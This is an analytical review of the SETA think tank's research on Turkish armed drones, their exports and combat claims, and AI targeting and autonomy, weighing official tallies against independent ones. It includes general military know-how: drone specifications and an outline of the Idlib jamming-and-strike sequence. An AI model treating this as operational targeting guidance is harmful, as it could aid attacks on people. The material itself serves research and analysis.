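# SETA Foundation research on Turkish armed drones, military AI and autonomous weapons

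## SETA, its authors and the weapons they study

SETA, the Foundation for Political, Economic and Social Research, is a think tank in Ankara with close ties to the Turkish government. Since about 2020 its researchers, chiefly Sibel Düz, have written on Turkey's armed drones, their use in war and the companies that build them, and more recently on artificial intelligence in targeting. An armed drone is an uncrewed aircraft that carries weapons. A person normally flies Turkey's armed drones and orders their strikes from a distance. *The Ascension of Turkey as a Drone Power* (Düz, 2020) traces the programme from the end of the 1980s, when the Turkish army acquired its first target drones from a foreign maker, to early 2020, when Turkey used its own armed drones against Syrian government forces in the province of Idlib.

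### The foundation and the government

SETA says it was founded in 2005, though other accounts give 2006. It calls itself an "independent, non-profit think tank" and has offices in Ankara, Istanbul, Washington, Berlin and Brussels. The Washington office, SETA DC, also calls itself "nonpartisan" and has the tax status of an American charity.

Outsiders mostly disagree with that description. Al-Monitor, a Middle East news site, reported in 2019 that SETA had close ties to President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and his Justice and Development Party (AKP). *The Uniformization of Think Tanks in Turkey*, a 2022 case study in the journal *SAGE Open*, classes SETA as a party-affiliated advocacy think tank that helps design AKP policy, supplies staff to the party's bureaucracy and defends its policies in public. Turkey had 48 think tanks in 2019, and the study treats SETA's dominance among them as a sign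 that the field has lost its pluralism.

The harshest descriptions of SETA come from Deutsche Welle (DW), Germany's international broadcaster, and were written by people with a stake in the matter. The claim that DW describes SETA as controlled by Erdoğan goes back to an opinion column, Mumay (2019), *What's next for journalism in the Erdogan era?*, in which the journalist Bülent Mumay wrote that SETA was "known to be in Erdogan's back pocket". SETA had just published a report of some 200 pages on journalists who worked for the Turkish services of foreign media, covering their careers and social media posts, and Mumay was one of them. *Erdogan's AKP basks in glow of loyal think tank* (2019), by DW's reporters, later called SETA a megaphone for government policy. The SETA report had given about 30 pages to DW and attacked 15 of its journalists. Burhanettin Duran, who then ran SETA, defended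 it as a research institution in a newspaper column, *On the criticism of SETA's media report* (2019).

Several people who worked at SETA have gone on to hold senior government posts. Daily Sabah's *Türkiye's prominent think tank SETA gets new coordinator* (2024) reported that Duran was SETA's general coordinator, its top post, from 2014 until May 2024, when Erdoğan made him deputy foreign minister. Nebi Miş, a political scientist who had directed SETA's political studies, succeeded him. In July 2025 Duran became head of the presidency's Directorate of Communications, which runs the government's messaging. He still held that post on 6 November 2026, when the state news agency Anadolu Ajansı covered a speech he gave in Istanbul. His predecessor at the directorate, Fahrettin Altun, had also worked at SETA, as had İbrahim Kalın, who was Erdoğan's spokesman for years.

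Less is public about SETA's funding, and SETA declined to tell DW who provides it. The German government said, in answer to a question from an opposition member of parliament, that SETA receives significant financing from the Albayrak family. Serhat Albayrak chairs the foundation's board, and his brother Berat, finance minister at the time, is Erdoğan's son-in-law. A Turkish opposition politician told DW that the government had exempted SETA from taxes in 2013. SETA reports that a body under the Turkish prime minister's office gave financial support to a convention of Balkan think tanks that SETA organised in June 2015. These accounts give no amounts and don't mention money from an arms company. But the Albayraks have a family connection to the drone industry, because Selçuk Bayraktar, the chairman of Baykar, which makes Turkey's best-known drones, is also Erdoğan's son-in-law.

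The evidence for closeness, in staff and in money, is good, but it doesn't show that Erdoğan or his office decides what SETA publishes, so "controlled" overstates it. The closeness more likely affects which sources the drone researchers use and which questions they don't ask. For example, when Düz writes that better target acquisition reduces civilian casualties, she cites the news service of TRT, the Turkish state broadcaster. But she also criticises the armed forces in the same paper. She observes that the air force mainly flies one type of drone while the army and the intelligence agency control another, and warns that this may leave the services poorly coordinated.

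SETA's reports, including *Deadly Algorithms* (Düz and Koçakoğlu, 2025), carry a notice that their conclusions are "solely those of its author(s)", so the views belong to a small number of people.

### The authors and their publications

Düz has a degree in international relations from the Middle East Technical University in Ankara. She joined SETA as a research assistant in 2014 and has been a researcher there since 2021, according to SETA's biography of her. Her subjects are military technology, counterterrorism and uncrewed systems. She studied terrorism and insurgency before turning to drones, and the early work reflects that background. Its main adversary is the PKK, the Kurdistan Workers' Party, which fought the Turkish state for decades.

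SETA's page on Gloria Shkurti Özdemir lists a master's thesis on how the United States came to present drones as a cure for terrorism and a doctorate on the military use of AI in the rivalry between the United States and China. Murat Aslan was an army officer from 1991 to 2017, according to the curriculum vitae published by Hasan Kalyoncu University (2023), and joined SETA in 2018. SETA adds that he served in Iraq, Afghanistan and Bosnia and has written a book on reforming Libya's security forces.

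Much of this work appears in or draws on two SETA projects. *Insight Turkey* is its academic journal, with Shkurti Özdemir as assistant editor. The Terrorism Analysis Platform, which SETA began in 2019 and Düz coordinates, is a database of terrorist attacks and counterterrorism operations. According to its own description, the platform covers 1970 to 2020 and is open-source, meaning that its compilers work from public material. It has since grown, and *Analysis of Turkish Terrorism Events Platform Data*, a Turkish study of PKK attacks, uses its records up to 2022. Düz's 2020 charts of armed-drone operations against the PKK and their results also come from the platform, so she both coordinates the database and interprets its data.

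The main publications, with a few from outside SETA by the same people, are these:

- July 2020: Düz, *The Ascension of Turkey as a Drone Power*, on the programme's history, the manufacturers, exports, and operations in Syria and Libya.
- About September 2021: SETA's *Q&A: Bayraktar AKINCI UCAV*, a short technical piece on what was then Turkey's newest armed drone.
- April 2022: Düz, *Unpacking the Debate on Turkish Drones*, her longer report on combat use, buyers and competitors.
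- September 2022: Shkurti Özdemir, *Conceptualizing the Rise of Türkiye as a Drone Power*, which the Arab Center in Doha published.
- February 2025: Düz and Muhammed Sefa Koçakoğlu, *Deadly Algorithms*, on Israel's use of AI in Gaza.
- July 2025: Emre Çıtak, *From Operator's to AI's Control*, an *Insight Turkey* article on the future of armed drones.
- April 2026: Shkurti Özdemir, a column in the newspaper *Daily Sabah* on AI in the American and Israeli operations against Iran.

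Düz has also written *Remote Control*, a SETA report on the killing of PKK leaders from the air, and Shkurti Özdemir has written an opinion piece on Turkey's 2026 AI strategy. Over six years the subject has shifted from aircraft to software, and from Turkey's weapons to other countries'. The drone papers are largely admiring, while the work on AI targeting, which so far deals mostly with Israel and the United States, is largely critical.

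### Who directs, who builds

The Presidency of Defence Industries (SSB) is the state body that directs weapons procurement and development. Under its leadership, in Düz's account, Turkish companies began work on drones in the early 1990s and stepped it up after 2004, partly because foreign suppliers proved unreliable. Four companies matter most for what follows:

- Baykar, a private company, makes the Bayraktar TB2 and the larger Akıncı.
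- Turkish Aerospace makes the Anka. It started the project in 2004 and first flew the aircraft in December 2010.
- STM makes the Kargu, a loitering munition of about six kilograms. A loitering munition is a small flying weapon that circles over an area and destroys itself by diving on a target.
- Roketsan makes the small guided munitions, above all the MAM series, that the TB2, Anka and Akıncı carry.

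| | TB2 | Anka-S | Akıncı |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded weight | 650 kg | 1,600 kg | about 6,000 kg |
| Payload | 55 kg | 200 kg | 1,350 kg |
| Endurance | up to 24 hours | up to 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Link to the operator | direct radio, about 150 km | satellite, over 1,000 km | satellite and direct radio |

Düz took the figures for the TB2 and the Anka-S, the satellite-controlled version of the Anka, from the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank in London. The figures describe the aircraft as of around 2020. The fleet sizes are less reliable than the dimensions. One of her charts lists 86 TB2s for Turkey and another lists 46, because the charts use different sources, and she doesn't reconcile them.

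The TB2 is a light propeller aircraft with a wingspan of 12 metres. It carries a daylight and infrared camera, a laser designator and up to four small missiles. The camera sends its picture to a ground station, where a crew member picks out the target and holds the laser on it. The missile then homes in on the reflected light. The aircraft can stay in the air for a day, but its control range is about 150 kilometres because it depends on a straight-line radio link to the ground station. A mountain or a jammer can break that link. The TB2 has been in service with the Turkish forces since 2014. According to Ifri (2023), a French research institute, the forces first used it against Kurdish armed groups inside Turkey in 2016, and later kept it over northern Syria while crewed combat aircraft stayed on the Turkish side of the border.

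Baykar began work on the Akıncı in 2017, first flew it in December 2019 and delivered the first aircraft on 29 August 2021. It has roughly nine times the TB2's weight and 25 times its payload. A satellite link lets it fly beyond the ground station's horizon, and SETA puts its range at 5,000 kilometres. Unlike the TB2, it can, at least on paper, carry a radar that sees through bad weather, fire air-to-air missiles, and launch cruise missiles from outside the reach of enemy air defences. SETA expected it to take over some missions from F-16 and F-4 fighters.

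Most of this was still to come when SETA published the piece. The delivered aircraft were certified for three small munitions of the MAM series, and certification for heavier weapons was under way. The headline figures for endurance and payload also don't apply to the same flight. In tests in July 2021, an Akıncı flew for 25 hours and 46 minutes, but two days later, carrying 1,360 kilograms, it flew for 13 hours and 24 minutes. Ukraine supplied the engines, 12 of them between 2018 and 2020, so an aircraft that symbolized Turkish self-reliance depended on a foreign supplier for a vital part.

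Baykar's newest combat aircraft, the Kızılelma, is jet-powered and meant to do some of the work of a fighter. It first flew in December 2022, months after Düz's longer report came out. In November 2025 Baykar announced that a Kızılelma had shot down a jet-powered target drone with an air-to-air missile in a test. The test shows little about how the aircraft would fare against a piloted fighter that fights back.

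### Four meanings of "autonomous"

The word "autonomous" has at least four meanings, and manufacturers who use it as a selling point are often describing quite different machines from the critics who use it as a warning.

An aircraft is autonomous in the weakest sense when a computer handles taxiing, take-off, cruise and landing, and the operator sets a course instead of working the controls. Airliners have done much of this for decades. When SETA lists "fully autonomous taxi, take off, cruise, landing" among the Akıncı's features, it means only this kind of autonomy.

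Automatic navigation requires more of the aircraft, which has to work out where it is and keep to its route even if it loses GPS signals. This matters in war because electronic warfare (detecting, jamming or deceiving an enemy's radars and radio links) often targets those signals first. SETA says the Akıncı has guidance that doesn't depend on GPS. In 2020 Düz likewise described the Kargu and two other STM products as the first Turkish loitering munitions with "autonomous navigation, surveillance, and reconnaissance abilities". The crew of an aircraft with these abilities can still make every decision about weapons.

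Software that proposes targets differs because it affects who is killed. Such a decision-support system sifts images, phone records or other data and presents people with a target or a ranked list; they formally decide whether to strike. Decision support is easily confused with autonomy. SETA's summary of *Deadly Algorithms* attributes "autonomous functionalities" to Habsora and Lavender, two Israeli systems that generate targets, on the grounds that they remove people from target detection and attack planning, although someone still has to approve the strike. Düz (2025) was more precise in a newspaper column on the same report, where she argued that decision support in Gaza had turned into "decision automation". She worries that approval becomes a formality, a claim that needs evidence about how people behave when they use the software.

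A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Diplomats at the United Nations call such weapons "lethal autonomous weapons". Some defensive systems already come close, though their targets are missiles. SETA's summary cites Israel's Iron Dome, which detects and intercepts incoming fire with little human intervention.

The TB2 belongs at the low end of this scale. It flies itself for long stretches, but a crew on the ground finds the target and orders the shot. The Akıncı also flies itself, can navigate without GPS, and may extend into the third meaning. SETA wrote in 2021 that the Akıncı's artificial intelligence "will enable high accuracy target acquisition". That could mean software that searches the camera image and suggests targets, or only keeps the camera fixed on a target the operator has already chosen. SETA doesn't specify which,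 and it cites a Turkish aviation news site rather than a test.

Nothing in SETA's account puts the Akıncı in the fourth category, and the training figures suggest it doesn't belong there. The first class of 125 trainees, for an initial batch of four aircraft, included 29 people to fly the Akıncı and 24 to operate its payload. An air force would have less use for these operators if it expected the aircraft to choose its own targets. The serious argument over whether a Turkish weapon has already attacked people by itself concerns the much smaller Kargu.

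## Documents and interviews on the defence industry and drone exports

SETA's work on the drone industry draws on official statements, company material and the trade press, and one report also uses interviews. SETA's researchers mainly argue that foreign governments' refusals led Turkey to build its own drones, and that the drones have since won Turkey customers and lasting partners.

### Did foreign refusals cause the programme?

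Düz begins her July 2020 history with Turkey's dependence on imports. No Turkish company could supply drones, so the army bought them abroad, starting with the British-made Banshee target drone in 1989. Germany donated Canadair CL-89 surveillance drones, which began flying in 1994, but the army soon withdrew them after accidents and supply problems. Gnat 750s from the American company General Atomics arrived in 1995 and served until 2005. Their footage of PKK movements came with a 20-minute delay, according to Shkurti Özdemir's 2022 paper for the Arab Center.

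In 2005 Turkey ordered ten unarmed Heron drones from Israel. The contractors had trouble fitting the camera, and Israel refused to provide spare parts. But Turkey also delayed the deal by suspending it in 2008–09 in protest at Israel's war in Gaza. By June 2010 Turkey was using the Herons to watch the Iraqi border. Eight years later the defence minister, Nurettin Canikli, claimed that Israel had deliberately sold Turkey defective aircraft. Düz repeats this accusation without technical evidence.

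Düz then describes the American refusal to sell Turkey drones. In December 2008 Turkey asked to buy four Predators and six Reapers, both armed drones, for use against the PKK. In 2010 President Obama told Erdoğan that Turkey's diplomacy over Iran's nuclear programme would make it harder to get the sale through Congress. Turkey asked for an unarmed version in 2014 and didn't get that either. In 2016 İsmail Demir, then head of SSB, said that Turkey no longer needed American drones. Düz concludes that strained ties with the West "pushed Turkey to become one of the world's leading manufacturers".

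Her own dates count against the strong version of this claim. She dates the first Turkish-made drone to 1990 (Shkurti Özdemir says 1992), the start of the Anka project to 2004 and the start of work on a TB2 prototype to 2007, all before the request of December 2008. She also writes that Turkey had to buy Israeli drones because it turned down an American offer in 2008, but Turkey had ordered Herons three years earlier.

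*Balancing aspiration and reality* (Kurç, Güvenç and colleagues, 2025) traces Turkey's wish for defence self-sufficiency to its disputes with Washington over Cyprus, especially the American arms embargo of 1975. It dates the shift to Turkish designs to 2004, when a new head took over the procurement agency now called SSB. That year the agency also offered large tenders to private companies for the first time, according to *Türkiye’s Growing Drone Exports*, a December 2023 commentary by the conflict-prevention organisation International Crisis Group.

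Kurç and colleagues add causes that have little to do with refusals. Foreign money was plentiful in the 2000s, Erdoğan was personally keen on weapons projects, and Turkey faced so few threats that it could wait years for deliveries. Shkurti Özdemir, by contrast, puts the "persistent threat of the PKK" first among her three causes, ahead of Western indifference to Turkey's security and the need for an independent foreign policy. The PKK threat explains why Turkey wanted drones better than it explains why Turkey chose to design its own.

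The refusals probably did speed up drone development. The TB2 first flew in April 2014, according to the BESA Center's *The Rise and Rise of Turkish Drone Technology* (2021), so the aircraft that Düz says flew in 2009 was presumably an earlier prototype. Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish private venture’s drone success obscures ‘Anka story’* reports that the project took under three years from its start to an aircraft ready for delivery. On that timing, Baykar and its partner Kale developed the TB2 while the Reaper request went unfulfilled. A Turkish Aerospace executive told Shephard's *DSA12* (2012) that the air force needed the Anka to replace its Herons, and that the company no longer got parts from Israel. But political pressure didn't bring the Anka into service quickly. The government ordered ten only in 2013, and the aircraft flew its first mission in 2016.

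Düz relies on public statements by Demir and Erdoğan to explain Turkey's motives. Shkurti Özdemir quotes Demir thanking the American government for its refusals, and also cites his article in a 2020 issue of SETA's journal Insight Turkey, *Transformation of Turkey's Defense Industry*. The issue also carried a commentary by Hulusi Akar, then defence minister. Demir's article, *Transformation of the Turkish Defense Industry*, runs from the Cyprus crisis of 1974 to the "steadfast commitment" of Erdoğan's governments. These men ran the programme and knew it well, but they also had an interest in presenting it as a story of national defiance. Kurç and colleagues argue that the ruling party uses this story to win support and to portray critics of the industry as enemies of the nation.

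The 2020 paper gives two figures for Turkey's TB2 fleet: 86, from a drone research centre at Bard College in New York, and 46, from the Royal United Services Institute. The BESA Center gives a third, 75 in 2019. Anyone who used the paper's figures to calculate what share of the fleet Turkey had lost in a war could get answers that differ by a factor of almost two.

### Twelve experts

SETA's *Unpacking the Debate on Turkish Drones* has a copyright date of 2021 but opens with the Russian invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 and cites news from as late as 8 April 2022. Düz builds it around interviews and quotes twelve experts, including an American analyst of the Russian military, an Azerbaijani military expert, a researcher in Zurich and the editor of a Turkish defence news site. Two of the twelve, Bilgehan Öztürk and Murat Aslan, work at SETA.

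Düz doesn't explain how she chose her twelve interviewees, whether she approached others, or how much of their answers she left out. She quotes no Armenians and nobody who speaks for civilians under the drones. In several questions, she assumes the drones have been successful. One asks how their "successes in Libya, Syria, Iraq, Nagorno-Karabakh and recently Ukraine" could contribute to exports, and another how they have served Turkey's interests and brought it "opportunities and diplomatic benefits". She didn't ask a similar question about drawbacks. Her list of buyers also relies heavily on Savunma SanayiST, a site edited by one of her interviewees.

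The interviews are still useful because some experts push back on the questions. Öztürk warns that competition in Africa will be fierce and notes that Algeria chose Chinese drones over Turkish ones. Mauro Gilli, the researcher in Zurich, points out that aircraft in the TB2's class are vulnerable to air defences and need electronic warfare and decoys to survive. The report is good evidence of what a group of mostly sympathetic specialists thought in early 2022, but it can't show how widely other specialists agreed.

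### Customers and partners

Düz's main export figure came from Selçuk Bayraktar, then Baykar's chief technology officer, who said in March 2022 that the company had signed contracts with 19 countries. Later counts are higher, though they don't all measure the same thing.

| Date | Countries | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 19 | Baykar's export contracts | Baykar, in Düz's report |
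| July 2022 | at least 23 | sales agreements for Turkish drones | Shkurti Özdemir |
| December 2023 | 33 | Baykar's exports of armed drones | Baykar, in Crisis Group's commentary |
| December 2023 | at least 26, and 7 awaiting delivery | states with Turkish drones, from any maker | Crisis Group's open-source count |

The number of aircraft delivered can differ considerably from the number announced. In 2020 Düz reported that Tunisia would buy six Ankas for $240 million, but in 2022 she put the order at three.

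By 2026 Turkey led the market for exported armed drones. *Turkey's Drone Industry*, published by the British institute BISI in January 2026, puts its share of "the drone market" at more than 65%, a figure that makes sense only for armed drone exports. Stein (2026), in *Low-tech cash cows and high-tech bottlenecks*, also calls the TB2 dominant in drone exports. Turkey's total defence exports rose from just over $3 billion in 2021 (Düz's figure) to more than $7.1 billion in 2024 (TRT World Research Centre, *Technological Advances in the Turkish Defence Industry*). Drones account for only part of that. A Turkish analyst told International Crisis Group that drones and their munitions made up about a quarter of the big defence companies' revenues in 2022, and Stein finds that many of the industry's main earners have been artillery shells, fuses and explosives.

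Düz thinks a drone sale matters less than what follows it, because the buyer needs training, spare parts and munitions for years. Some buyers also become partners. Qatar invests in Turkish defence projects, and Ukraine agreed to host a drone factory and supply engines for Baykar's next aircraft. Gilli adds that some armies may want Turkey's tactics as well as its machines, which helps explain why the "combat-proven" label attracts buyers.

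Crisis Group describes much the same mechanism more critically. Ankara gains leverage over its customers because only Turkish companies make the guided munitions that fit some of the drones, and because customers depend on Turkey for software upgrades and camera maintenance. It is harder to say whether this amounts to new influence. Nigeria signed a military training agreement with Turkey in 2018, four years before it bought Turkish drones, so the sale may have resulted from existing ties.

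Aslan told Düz that other suppliers may cut off the flow of arms when it suits them, and he presented Turkey as the better choice. But Turkey's customers are also exposed to the kind of interruption that Turkey complains of. A Turkish official told Crisis Group that Turkey briefly suspended drone exports to Ethiopia after American criticism.

### Embargoes and export controls

Turkey was also vulnerable because its drones contained foreign parts. Germany and Canada restricted exports after Turkey's offensive in north-eastern Syria in October 2019. According to Düz, Germany had shipped no drone components since then. Canada signalled in June 2020 that it might again allow sales of Wescam cameras for the TB2, but stopped them again that autumn after Azerbaijan had used TB2s against Armenian forces. The German company Hensoldt offered a replacement camera. According to Düz, it admitted setting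 up a South African subsidiary for this purpose but denied breaking German export law. The Turkish company Aselsan has since helped to equip TB2s with cameras.

The Carnegie Endowment estimates that a two-month European embargo after the 2019 offensive cost about $1 billion in lost production. Crisis Group judges that each new round of sanctions also seems to have spurred Turkish production, which supports the weaker form of the self-reliance argument.

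Düz calls for clear international rules on exports of both commercial and military drones, but adds that the rules should not harm the industry. These two aims seem hard to reconcile in the cases that matter. Canada's export control withheld a part because of how the finished weapon was being used, and Düz lists this among the obstacles that Turkish exporters had to overcome. Samuel Bendett, one of her own experts, also points out that determined buyers can go through third countries and that sellers can relabel military components as civilian.

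She also writes that Turkey, "committed to international humanitarian law", weighs the risk that buyers will misuse its drones or kill people by accident. She cites no source for this and names no sale that Turkey refused. Turkish officials told Crisis Group in more detail that the defence ministry reviews each sale with the foreign ministry and SSB, that Turkey bars sales to countries it expects to break humanitarian or human rights law, and that contracts forbid buyers to target civilians. Some Western experts told Crisis Group that Ankara asks no questions.

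Several cases in Crisis Group's commentary cast doubt on the official account. In 2022, international media reported that Ethiopian forces had used Turkish drones against civilians in the war in Tigray, which both governments denied. Turkey has also sold drones to Mali and Burkina Faso, which Western governments have been reluctant to arm. In December 2023, a Nigerian drone strike mistakenly killed at least 85 civilians at a religious gathering, though reports that the drone was Turkish are unverified. Turkey has shown it can act on such concerns by suspending sales to Ethiopia, but it did so under American pressure, so the suspension is weak evidence that its own reviews work.

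Crisis Group worries more broadly about escalation, because cheap drones that put no pilot at risk make it politically easier to start a fight. Some Turkish officials replied that drones let weak states deter strong ones. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably varies from conflict to conflict.

International law does little to constrain Turkey here. Turkey has signed the Arms Trade Treaty, which obliges exporters to assess and reduce such risks, but as of December 2023 its parliament had not ratified it. The Missile Technology Control Regime is a voluntary arrangement among exporting states, and Turkey's armed drones fell below its thresholds, at least as the United States then interpreted them.

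### How self-reliant is the industry?

When Turkey unveiled the Anka in July 2010, Peter Singer of the Brookings Institution predicted in *Turkey unveils drone plane* (2010) that the country's defence industry would stay dependent on foreign builders "for a while". It depends on them less now, and Kurç and colleagues find that Turkey, which used to import whole weapons, now mostly imports subsystems and components. Haluk Görgün, the head of SSB, put the foreign share at 20% of Turkey's needs, measured in money, but the lack of a cheap part can still ground an aircraft. His stated aim was to have weapons that Turkey can use without anyone's approval, which is more modest than full self-sufficiency.

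Strategic autonomy is a state's ability to arm itself and act without the permission of foreign suppliers. Güvenç (2026), in *Can Turkey's defense industry deliver strategic autonomy for Ankara?*, calls the match between that goal and Turkey's industry "more rhetorical than real". Turkey still imports engines for tanks, aircraft and ships and seekers for air-to-air missiles, and it has gone back to buying complete fighters (20 Eurofighter Typhoons). Stein adds that many components each have only one supplier, either state-owned or newly founded, so one failure could stop production.

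Drones are the industry's best example of reducing foreign dependence. A column in *Daily Sabah* credits a Turkish engine, the PD170, with ending dependence on foreign engines for the Anka, the Aksungur and the TB3, a newer Baykar drone. That is progress, but it doesn't extend to jet engines. In 2022, the engines planned for the Kızılelma were Ukrainian, and in 2026 Stein still found bottlenecks in the precision manufacturing of jet engines.

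### The same argument, applied to AI

Shkurti Özdemir extends the case for self-reliance to software in SETA's *Türkiye’s 2026 AI Strategy and the Logic of Middle Power Autonomy*, first published in *Daily Sabah* on 2 January 2026. The "strategy" is the government's Presidential Annual Program for 2026, not the separate AI Action Plan for 2026–2030. She argues that states can now depend on others for data, AI models, cloud services and computing power as well as hardware, and that Turkey needs enough control over these to use AI in security without relying on outside systems.

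She reports that the government treats AI as a foundation of military modernisation and backs research on autonomous platforms, coordinated drone operations, and AI-based surveillance and electronic warfare systems. She expects AI to link sensors, decision-support tools and commanders, whereas earlier projects might have added it to one aircraft at a time. Military and civilian work would benefit each other, since software that coordinates drones could help run logistics and civilian image recognition could be used in weapons.

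The article describes intentions and gives no budgets or delivery dates for the military projects. Shkurti Özdemir doesn't discuss who would approve a strike when software links the sensor to the weapon, or who would make the processors for the national computing capacity she wants. If Turkey has to import the processors, it will face the same problem with AI that it has had with engines. SETA also works with the industry on AI. Daily Sabah's *In AI, Türkiye wants to replicate gains achieved in defense industry* lists it among the institutions cooperating on a Turkish language model that Baykar and the T3 Foundation are developing.

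## Battlefield counts from Syria, Libya and Nagorno-Karabakh

Three wars in 2019 and 2020 gave Turkish drones the "combat-proven" label that helps sell them. Turkey flew them against the Syrian army in Idlib, Libya's government used them to defend Tripoli, and Azerbaijan used them to retake land in and around Nagorno-Karabakh. Düz covered Syria and Libya in July 2020, and SETA's 2022 report added Karabakh and the first weeks of the war in Ukraine. Most figures for what the drones achieved come from the side that flew them.

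### Idlib: two official tallies

In late February 2020, an attack on a Turkish convoy in Idlib killed 33 soldiers. Turkey responded with Operation Spring Shield, an air and artillery campaign against Syrian government forces. Düz's list of Syrian losses includes 3,400 troops, 156 tanks and eight air-defence systems. Her source is a newspaper report of 8 March 2020 on a speech by Erdoğan.

Three years later, Düz and Üzen (2023), in *Remote Control*, gave a different tally for the same operation, this time from the defence ministry's website.

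| | Erdoğan, March 2020 | Defence ministry, as of March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government troops | 3,400 | 3,473 |
| Tanks | 156 | 93 |
| Artillery and rocket launchers | 108 | 67 |
| Armoured vehicles | 24 | 36 |
| Air-defence systems | 8 | 10 |
| Helicopters | 8 | 8 |
| Aeroplanes | 3 | 3 |

The tank count fell by 63, or 40%, while some other entries grew, as tallies normally do when late reports come in. Reclassifying tanks as armoured vehicles can explain only part of the drop, because the combined total for both also fell, from 180 in Erdoğan's list to 129 in the ministry's. The ministry may have removed duplicates or vehicles that were only damaged. Düz and Üzen don't mention the difference, although Düz had published the earlier figures herself. The lower tank figure is probably the safer one to use, but it still comes from a party to the war.

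An independent count of visually confirmed losses includes a tank only if a photograph or video shows the wreck and the compiler has checked that it isn't already on the list. To confirm Erdoğan's claim, the compiler would need pictures of 156 different wrecked tanks. The method misses losses that nobody photographed or filmed, gives little idea of how many soldiers died, and often can't establish which weapon hit a vehicle. Losses to drones are also more likely to be counted than losses to howitzers, because drones film their own strikes.

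An official tally can include losses that nobody filmed, but it can also count one tank twice if a drone crew and an artillery battery both report it, and outsiders can't check the entries. A visual count gives a minimum, so a government claim above it is unproven but not necessarily false. Düz doesn't compare either of the two official tallies with a visual count.

According to a film by Baykar, the TB2's manufacturer, TB2s flew for 2,000 hours over Idlib and made 80% of all flights in the operation. Düz doesn't specify whether "all flights" includes crewed jets. Either way, the 80% figure doesn't measure how much the TB2s destroyed.

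### Jammers, spotters and shooters

SETA's own explanation of the success in Idlib makes the drone one part of a larger system. Feridun Tasdan, a professor at Western Illinois University, described most of it in SETA's 2022 report, and Düz's 2020 paper fills in the link to the artillery. It works roughly like this:

1. Aircraft and ground stations listen for the enemy's radar signals and work out where the radars are.
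2. Jamming vehicles, such as the Turkish-made KORAL, blind or deceive those radars. One technique records the radar's own pulse and sends back an altered copy, so that the radar operator sees something false.
3. A drone searches the ground with its camera and finds a target.
4. A second drone circling nearby fires at the target, or the first drone sends its picture and coordinates to artillery or jets, which strike instead.

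Some of the Syrian air-defence systems were mobile, and Tasdan thought it would have been "very risky" for drones to look for them without this support. The drones also needed protection from Syrian aircraft. According to Düz, Turkish F-16s worked with a radar aircraft from outside Syrian airspace and helped to shoot down Syrian Su-24 jets that were interfering with the drones. Two of the three aeroplanes in Erdoğan's tally were Su-24s, so the drones did not shoot those two down.

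This makes it hard to credit the results to the aircraft. Neither tally divides the losses by weapon, so a tank that a TB2 finds and a howitzer destroys appears only as one lost tank. The Idlib campaign showed that drones can operate against air defences that someone else is jamming, which weakens the claim in SETA's 2022 report that Turkish drones proved advanced air defences "archaic". A buyer who gets the TB2 without the jammers, the listening aircraft and the trained crews shouldn't expect the same results.

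### Libya

From 2019 Turkey supported the Government of National Accord (GNA), the UN-recognised government in Tripoli, against Khalifa Haftar, whose forces were advancing on the city from the east. SETA's 2022 report credits Turkish drones with halting that advance. According to the 2020 paper, an air strike in April 2020 destroyed a cargo plane carrying ammunition for Haftar's forces. On 17 and 18 May GNA operations destroyed Pantsir-S1 systems, which are Russian-made vehicles armed with short-range anti-aircraft missiles and guns. The GNA also took Watya airbase on 18 May with the help of Turkish drones. The paper also reports that STM's Kargu appeared in Libya that month.

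Düz doesn't say how many Pantsirs were destroyed. She cites a Turkish defence website summarising Russian media, and she takes the nickname "Pantsir Killers" from social media. Her account of the early fighting is also muddled about who held Mitiga airport. She writes that TB2s struck it while Haftar controlled it, but the article she cites is headed "Seen at the GNA-Held Airbase", and she later measures the drones' operating range from Mitiga.

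Her larger omission is the number of drones lost, even though she cites an article called *Drone Losses Impact Turkey's Fighting in Libya* for a technical point about radio relays. Péria-Peigné's (2023) study for Ifri, *TB2 Bayraktar*, finds that the GNA's side lost a significant number of drones in the air and on the ground, which he takes as evidence that the system is vulnerable. He agrees that the drones destroyed Pantsirs, and adds that they made up for the weakness of the government's artillery. He concludes that they were not a strategic game changer, but were enough of a threat for Russia to strengthen Haftar's air defences.

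SETA's account gives only one side's losses, so it's impossible to work out how many drones the GNA lost for each Pantsir it destroyed. Losing several cheap drones to destroy one expensive air-defence vehicle may be a good exchange.

### Nagorno-Karabakh

Azerbaijan's war with Armenia in autumn 2020 lasted 44 days. In SETA's 2022 report, the Azerbaijani military expert Agil Rustamzade estimates that drone strikes destroyed 63% of the Armenian units' military assets. Düz warns that this is "a claim based on estimated data", but she doesn't explain how he reached the figure.

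The report doesn't give the total needed to calculate the 63% figure. "Military assets" could mean only tanks and guns, or it could include every truck. The calculation would also require knowing what Armenian forces had when the war began, what they lost, and which losses were caused by drones rather than artillery or ground troops. In the same passage, Düz cites an article on the TB2 in Karabakh by Oryx, a website that counts losses from photographs and video, but she doesn't compare its count with Rustamzade's estimate. The comparison would have been limited anyway, because a visual count can show how many vehicles were destroyed but not the size of the original force.

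The 63% figure is also not specific to Turkish drones. According to Péria-Peigné, Azerbaijan had only about 20 TB2s, bought shortly before the war, and he suspects that Turks may have helped operate them. They flew alongside the Harop, an Israeli loitering munition. Azerbaijan also sent radio-controlled civilian aircraft as decoys, which drew out the Armenian air defences and revealed their positions. Armed drones then destroyed those defences. Once the sky was safer, the TB2s turned to attacking tanks, artillery and supply vehicles.

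The evidence that drones mattered greatly in Karabakh is still good. Péria-Peigné and SETA agree on the sequence of events, and International Crisis Group also judges that Turkish-supplied drones and other equipment helped Azerbaijan recapture much of the territory it had lost in the 1990s. But the drones may do much worse against a better-equipped opponent. Rustamzade told Düz that Armenian troops never found an effective defence against them.

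### What the TB2 can't do, and what happened in Ukraine

SETA's researchers acknowledge the aircraft's weaknesses. In 2020 Düz warned that the TB2 and the Anka are vulnerable to surface-to-air missiles at low altitude, that losses may mount in a long war, and that the pace of air operations would then depend on how quickly factories could replace lost aircraft. She also noted that operators in Libya had to set up ground relay stations because of the TB2's limited control range. The divided command she worried about would be another weakness, since the method used in Idlib depends on close coordination.

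Péria-Peigné judges the TB2 an average performer at a low price. It carries little, cruises at about 130 kilometres an hour, and costs less than $5 million. Crisis Group puts the American Reaper at about $20 million. Its view of the TB2 is more favourable but compatible with Péria-Peigné's, as it finds that the drone generally costs less or performs better than rival models. The lower price lets buyers risk a TB2 where they might hold back a Reaper, and by September 2022 Baykar could build more than 200 a year.

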